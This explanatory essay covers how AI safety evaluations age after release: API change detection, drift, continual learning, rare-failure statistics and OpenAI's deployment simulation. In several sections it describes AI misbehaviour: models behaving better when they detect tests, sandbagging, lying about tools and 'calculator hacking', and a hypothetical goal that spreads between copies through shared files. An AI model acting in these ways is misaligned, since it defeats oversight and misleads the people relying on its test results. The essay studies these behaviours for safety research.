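*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works even when a provider hides token probabilities. It searches for inputs on which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which is likelier. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts for every model, so testers don't have to search for new ones after each change.

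These methods detect change but don't measure hazard. A harmless hardware upgrade could register as a change, and a provider could loosen a filter for dangerous requests without affecting the reply to the letter "x".

### The same name and version, with different behaviour

Providers usually add their own instructions to each request, and many also filter requests and answers. Such safeguards can matter a lot even between models with the same weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

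In June 2026, *the name is not the model* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro by sending it 100 harmful requests both directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. Eleven AI models graded the answers. By their median judgement, the model complied with 57 per cent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google. The model had been told to be as helpful as possible, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

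Two routes within OpenRouter reported the same dated version, but one complied with about 27 per cent of the requests and the other with only a few per cent. Compliance for that version also changed over time. By a simpler automated count, it was 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19 per cent in five tests over twelve days.

This test covered one model and 100 requests, and individual answers were noisy, with 36 of the 100 decisions flipping between the first two runs. It shows that a large gap can exist under one version name, but it doesn't show how common such gaps are or whether the weights, the instructions or something else differed.

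Ordinary variation in how computers process requests is probably too small to explain the gap. Providers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly affect the calculations. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* estimates that batch size changed only 0.16 per cent of the safety results in its main test. In a smaller test, a software setting that makes the calculations independent of batch size removed the changes.

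Compression is a bigger concern. Companies often store a model's weights with less numerical precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) objects that developers apply the original model's safety evaluation to the compressed copy and rarely test the copy itself.

A provider can check for such effects by sending the same requests to the system before and after every update. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests that get a different outcome, such as an answer instead of a refusal. Suppose a provider tests a system on 1,000 dangerous requests, and a new filter makes it refuse 30 that it used to answer and answer 10 that it used to refuse. The measure is then 4 per cent. The system answers 20 fewer dangerous requests, but the hazard could still rise if the 10 new answers are the most harmful. The measure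 also misses requests that the system answered both times but more dangerously after the update, so the provider has to read the answers as well.

### How quickly one agent's test results went out of date

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) tracks an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, sound quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index.

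The raw average barely moved over the five months because a stricter reviewer joined partway through. Reviewer A scored alone until 21 May, when reviewer B began scoring about half of each batch. Within the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual interview scores).

Zhang and Esposito separated the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's. They first compared A's and B's scores within each batch. Both reviewers scored the same agent, so a consistent gap must come from the reviewers, unless one of them got harder interviews. They then subtracted that gap and compared the batches. Between 9 May and 10 August the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations. B's arrival had lowered it by 0.34, so the adjusted score rose by about 0.48. After smoothing out random variation between batches, they estimated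 the rise over the whole study at 0.53.

The result doesn't depend entirely on this adjustment. Reviewer A scored every batch, and A's scores alone rose at a similar pace. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. However, we can't tell from the scores whether the agent improved or both reviewers gradually became more lenient.

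A rising average can also hide severe failures. The estimated share of interviews with a critical failure, such as losing data or dropping the call, rose from 2.8 per cent in March to 6.3 per cent in May, then fell to 2.5 per cent in August. Anyone estimating a hazard rate would have to track this share rather than the index.

The firm released three updates during the study, but the index moved mostly at other times. The largest jump came around 1 June, seven weeks after the previous update. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier of the underlying model may have altered it without changing its name. The candidates also changed. Software jobs rose from 17 to 27 per cent of interviews between March and May, and referrals fell from 79 per cent of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44 per cent for those posted in August. The data can't separate these explanations,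 and a real deployment may go through several of the four kinds of change at once.

Zhang and Esposito then asked how long a test result stays useful if the firm stops testing. They measure uncertainty as a variance, which is the square of a standard deviation:

uncertainty after s weeks = P + q × s

P is the uncertainty left after the last batch, and q is the uncertainty that unexplained movement adds each week, both expressed as variances. Their estimate of the weekly movement is 0.086 standard deviations, so q is 0.086 squared, or about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply a P of about 0.003. The largest change they saw around an update was 0.20 standard deviations, which is 0.04 when squared. The uncertainty reaches 0.04 after (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. From then on, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of 0.20 standard deviations had happened.

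The true figure could be from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give only a rough estimate of q. The formula also assumes that the agent drifts a little every week, but the index moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito excluded the three updates and the jump around 1 June, their estimate of the remaining drift was zero. The five-week estimate therefore depends heavily on that one unexplained jump.

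The agent became more reliable during these months, so by August a score from March would have understated its reliability. A developer that relies on an old test result may therefore be either too cautious or too confident.

### How often to test

The same model gives a rule for the best interval between tests:

h* = √(2c / κq)

- h* is the best number of weeks between tests.
- c is the cost of one test.
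- κ (kappa) is how much each unit of uncertainty costs the firm per week, through decisions based on a wrong estimate.
- q is the uncertainty that each week adds.

The rule balances the cost of testing against the cost of uncertainty. If the firm tests every h weeks, testing costs c / h per week, so longer intervals reduce that cost. But uncertainty grows between tests. It starts near zero and reaches q × h just before the next test, so it averages qh / 2 and costs κqh / 2 per week. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal. Setting c / h equal to κqh / 2 and solving for h gives the rule.

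Because of the square root, the firm should test twice as often if an agent drifts four times as fast, and half as often if tests become four times as expensive. The simple formula works only if each test is large enough that its random error is small compared with the drift between tests. It also assumes that the loss from an error grows with the square of the error.

Zhang and Esposito didn't know κ, so they couldn't say whether the firm tested at the right interval. But we can calculate the κ that would make its two-week interval the best one. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 per two-week batch. With that cost and Zhang and Esposito's estimate of q, κ would have to be about $240,000, which means that an error of 0.1 standard deviations in the firm's estimate of the agent would cost it about $2,400 a week.

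The five-week figure applies to one interviewing agent and is weak evidence of how fast cyberattack risk changes. Still, a developer could estimate its own q by repeatedly testing the same deployed system, then use that estimate to choose a testing interval instead of a fixed six months. In the model, testing has value only if the firm can act on the results. The firm with the interviewing agent got new findings every two weeks but updated the agent only three times in five months, so faster repairs might have helped it more than extra tests.

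### Learning during use

A system with frozen weights can still have a memory. A chatbot that remembers a user's name, for example, has stored it in a file that it reads before answering. Such memory can change the hazard, because two copies with identical weights may behave differently if one has months of notes from a user who taught it to ignore certain rules.

Continual learning goes further, because the weights themselves change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the consequences with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests at release, but six months later those results could be wrong in three ways:

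- Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be honest, so CodeBot learns to refuse less often.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

New learning can overwrite a model's safety training even without an attacker, because both are stored in the same weights. An operator can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights. More frequent testing may not solve the problem, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests.

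One proposed remedy is a drift bound, which requires a new evaluation once the deployed model has moved a set distance from the tested one. Choosing a distance that reflects danger is difficult, since a small change in the weights can remove a model's refusals. The Oxford paper also suggests logging what a model learns, keeping its safety behaviour in a part that doesn't learn, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals survive each update. It acknowledges that these ideas are immature and that frontier models don't yet learn this way at scale, which it expects to remain true for some time.

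### Motives that spread between copies

A model's motives could also get worse after release without any change to its weights. Suppose a model behaves well in nearly all situations but occasionally adopts a harmful goal when given an unusually ambitious task. Testers may never see this, because the trigger is rare or occurs only in real use. A copy that adopts the goal might pass it to other copies through notes in a shared file, instructions in code they read, or text published online. If the goal is long-term, the copy would even have a reason to spread it, since more copies could work towards it.

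Most worries about deception concern a model that hides its motives throughout training and testing. Here the model has no such motives to hide until after it passes its tests, so the danger could arise in a less capable model.

Spread between copies could multiply the hazard rate, as it does in an epidemic. If each affected copy influences 0.5 others on average, each original case leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 cases, including the original. With an average of 0.9, the total is 10. At 1 or above, the spread continues until it runs out of copies or somebody stops it. A release test could therefore measure the rate of original cases correctly and still greatly underestimate the harm. More shared memory or more contact between agents would raise the hazard even if each copy responded to its inputs exactly as before.

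Such spread between copies seems unlikely at present, because current models are not reliable or stealthy enough to carry out long plans unnoticed, and each copy normally sees only its own inputs. Operators can log and wipe shared files, or limit which agents may write to them. A developer can also point to earlier models in which no such spread occurred.

These replies weaken as models improve. Models that are better at planning and hacking could more easily influence other copies unnoticed, and companies have commercial reasons to give agents longer memories and more shared information. A clean record with earlier models is useful evidence only if the next model has similar abilities and a similar job. Developers could measure the spread directly by planting a harmless odd habit in one agent and counting how many others adopt it. The number would depend on the deployment as much as on the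 model, so they would have to repeat the test whenever they connected the agents in a new way.

### Which changes create a new generation?

Because a generation here is a set of weights, the four kinds of change fall into different places in a life table.

| Change | Same generation? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | No | A new model at age zero, with its own release test |
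| New instructions, filters or hardware | Yes | A change in hazard at the model's current age |
| Stored memories, or behaviour that spreads between copies | Yes | A change in hazard, with failures that may be linked |
| Learning that alters the weights | Not strictly | A new model each time it drifts past a limit set in advance |
| Different users or tasks | Yes | A change in hazard per task, and in exposure if total use changes |

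A compressed copy has new weights, so it is strictly a new generation, but keeping a separate table for every compressed copy would soon become unmanageable. A developer could test each compressed version once and treat it as the original if its hazard is about the same as the original's.

Whether a change creates a new generation doesn't determine whether the system needs a new test. Removing a filter doesn't create a new generation, but it could raise the hazard far more than a minor update to the weights. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose rules based mainly on behaviour. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a smaller measurable drift would require updated documentation. The provider would also have to disclose changes to parts such as filters and system instructions, whatever their effect. The thresholds are only illustrative so far, and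 a provider could learn to pass a fixed set of test questions while its system's other behaviour drifted.

A rule for retesting depends on a record of what the last test covered. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies of AI models, chosen for variety rather than at random. Only seven identified the exact version they had tested. In a typical study, the newest model was about nine months old when the study appeared. Iacono notes that such results remain valid for the systems tested, and that findings about how people use AI may stay relevant longer than scores or rankings. But if a study doesn't identify the exact version, a later researcher can't tell whether a different score comes from an older model or a new one.

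## Whether tests can predict rare failures over a lifetime of use

A release test can miss a model's worst failures because testers run thousands of trials and customers may run billions. This is true even if the model's weights, safeguards, tools and users never change after the test, so that its hazard rate is constant.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of uses to show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures when widely used. For example, a model that fails once in a million uses and one that fails once in a hundred million would both almost certainly pass 10,000 trials. Over a billion uses, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10.

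### The rule of three

If a model fails with a small probability p on each independent use, the lifetime formula puts the chance of n uses without a failure at about exp(−np). This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. That gives the rule of three for a test with no failures:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95 per cent of such tests would have produced at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well when n is above 30.

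After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 10,000 uses. If people then use the model a billion times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to 3 failures per billion uses, the tester would need a billion clean trials, as many as the number of uses in the model's whole service life.

The upper bound is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in further calculations. Suppose a tester checks each of the 10,000 answers for 100 kinds of harm and finds none. The 100 bounds add up to 300 per 10,000. But no answer contained any of the harms, so the bound for all of them together is still 3 per 10,000.

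Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test result with what people already knew. The starting assumption matters a great deal when the test produces no failures. If the tester treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 10,000 clean trials is about 1 in 10,000. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 20,000. Over a billion uses, those rates would mean about 100,000 and 50,000 failures. A developer with good records could instead start from the failure rates of earlier model generations.

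A test that finds no harm may also provide almost no evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that this is true of any test of feasible size when the harm rate is below some threshold. A model that causes harm once in a million uses would pass a test of 10,000 trials 99 per cent of the time, and a perfectly safe model would always pass, so a pass hardly distinguishes them.

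### What counts as a trial

The rule of three works only if n counts independent trials that represent the use in question. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can go directly into the formula. A reported 0 per cent gives no bound without the number of trials, and it may be rounded. The paper selected one claim per developer, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

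Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 responses can provide far less information than 2,000 independent trials if the responses share users, conversation histories or retrieved documents. Suppose the 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations, and all the responses in a conversation succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is then 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

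A model's failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks it is given. In an example that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. The failure rate would be about 13 per cent for a user whose work was nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second, and about 41 per cent if those proportions were reversed. If a model's users gradually moved from the first mix to the second, its hazard would roughly triple with age.

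Counting the faults that testers find and fix doesn't give a failure rate either. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Similarly, a red team that blocks 100 obscure jailbreaks may improve safety less than a team that blocks a single popular jailbreak.

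### Making rare failures easier to find

According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million ordinary trials. Researchers have therefore adapted methods that make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimated rate to account for this.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of harmful answers of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would find no harmful answer in about 95 per cent of tests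 of the same size.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. If a tester keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, generates variations on them, and again keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent the worst hundredth of the original distribution. Two more rounds reach the worst 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the team estimated the probability of extreme behaviour such as excessively long answers. But a program assembled the prompts from random numbers, and the team cautions that its results are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

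*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes another approach, in which testers repeatedly update an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a previously unseen failure. They stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The true chance cannot rise during testing if the inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. After release, new tools and new users can change that distribution, and the chance of an unseen failure can then rise.

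### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred queries of the kind the model will get after release.
2. For each query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour.
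3. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, to forecast the score of the worst query among n.

If S is the share of queries with a score above ψ, the line is log S = aψ + b. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives:

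forecast score of the worst query among n = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast score rises as n grows. If p is 10^(−k), a straight line means that k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the hypothetical example in the table below, k shrinks by a quarter each time.

| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
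|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values in large samples tend towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores. They also assume that test queries and queries after release come from the same distribution.

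To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to draw a harmful answer. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, which could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

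The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when the team used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

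The method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72 per cent of the time. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first method predicted 75 per cent of the cases where some later query succeeded more than half the time but no test query had.

These forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as they tested. They did not study changes in how people use a model or attackers who adapt to it.

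### When the test lacks the worst kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Such errors can arise if the line curves at high scores, or if the test contains none of the most dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum studied the second problem with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks (the average is 0.14), while a deployment of 891 prompts contains about three. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict what the optimised attacks will do.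 When the test included only the mildest family of prompts, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. The training also made the worst failures much less likely. But a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked thousands of longer replies after training and found no leaks. They trained only models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

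A model in service for a year will receive kinds of input that did not exist when it was released, so no test before release could have included them. If some of these inputs are more dangerous than anything in the test, the forecast will be too low, as it was for the optimised attacks.

### Replaying recent conversations

OpenAI avoids having to invent test queries by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

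1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have AI graders count each known kind, and use the result as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content or harmful influence on users, and the other nine included lying about tools and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web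 browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

The table gives a selection of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | Predicted | Observed after release | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
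| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the software ran the model. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

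The team improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and filed new predictions on 20 April 2026, about six weeks after the originals. The table shows the new predictions, so its figures are not strictly pre-release forecasts, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. This advantage is useful because a developer needs a forecast most when a new model behaves differently from the last one, though 11 cases are not many.

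The method can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 failures in a billion messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teams and targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

### Borrowed users and a two-week check

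The simulation tests the new model's weights on the previous model's users. Similarly, a period life table uses the death rates of today's eighty-year-olds to estimate a newborn's risk of dying at that age. Both results are reliable only if the conditions they are based on still apply when the new model is in use and when the newborn reaches eighty.

OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from 7 to 21 days after release, so the check can't show whether the same forecasts would hold at ten months.

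Williams and colleagues found some evidence about ageing by tracking weekly rates for earlier models, over about three months in the case of GPT-5. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during this time, so the cause is unclear. Still, a single rate measured at release would have described the following months poorly.

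The team also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations that were between one and three years old. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95 per cent of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Old conversations can still give a rough forecast for ordinary chat, which suggests that a forecast made at release might lose accuracy fairly slowly for that kind of use.

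Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another AI model simulated the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, an AI judge could no longer tell the simulation from real sessions. But Williams and colleagues warn that none of their results show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

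### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. For every group of traditional tests, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent for real conversations and 5.1 per cent for simulated ones.

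That shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but the model may not think about tests while working. Its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8 per cent of cases in tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of its own goals), compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

A large test can be almost useless if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those trials. Only about 100 trials then give any information about its behaviour in real use, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Adding other kinds of test may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

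Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem for now. However, OpenAI's graders detect several kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and they could miss this deception if future models learned to hide their intentions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a sophisticated system might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Good behaviour in a test could then never be strong evidence of good motives.

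### Attackers and shared causes

Attackers don't pick their inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model produce something dangerous, and somebody finds and shares one. If attackers then send 1 per cent of all requests and use that prompt every time, the failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The hazard increases 10,000-fold with no change to the weights, and no number of randomly chosen trials before release could have ruled this out.

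Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests for misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. With new software around it, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using versions of a model without safety training, but they lose that advantage if somebody steals or publishes the weights.

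Failures can also cluster because they share a cause, such as a broken filter or a corrupted document that many conversations use. Suppose such a fault occurs on one day in 200 and ruins 100,000 conversations each time. A test that samples a million conversations from one two-week period has a 93 per cent chance of missing it. For this risk, n is the number of days. After 14 days without a fault, the upper bound on the share of days with one is about 19 per cent, however many conversations the test includes.

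### Which forecasts can be checked after release

Frequent, minor harms give a developer plenty of data soon after release. In OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the rate of calculator hacking implies roughly 250 cases, enough to show that the forecast was wrong. A developer could repeat the count every month for the same version to learn how the hazard changes with age, then apply that pattern to the next generation. Outsiders generally can't do this, because incident records don't give the exact version or the amount of use.

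If a model has caused no catastrophes in service, the rule of three applies to its service record just as it does to a test. After a billion uses without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is 3 per billion uses. If that were the true rate, the lifetime formula would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next billion uses.

The Bayesian estimates are lower but not reassuring. If all rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a first catastrophe in the next billion uses is 50 per cent. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 29 per cent. These percentages are the same for any long clean record followed by an equally long period of use, so a clean record alone can't show that a model will be safe for as long again.

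A low estimate of the risk of catastrophe has to rest partly on evidence other than testing, such as proof that the model lacks a skill or can't reach a system it would need to cause one. Zhao accepts design evidence, containment and monitoring as supplements to testing if the assessor states what each contributes.

Monitoring could also warn developers of some severe failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live use and updating the forecast as the model ages. The forecast would then rely on data from the model's current users instead of data borrowed from other users, and the developer could restrict the model if the probabilities rose too far. This works only for harms that somebody has thought to measure, and only if near misses come before the first failure, which they may not, since an entirely new kind of attack might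 succeed on the first day it is used.
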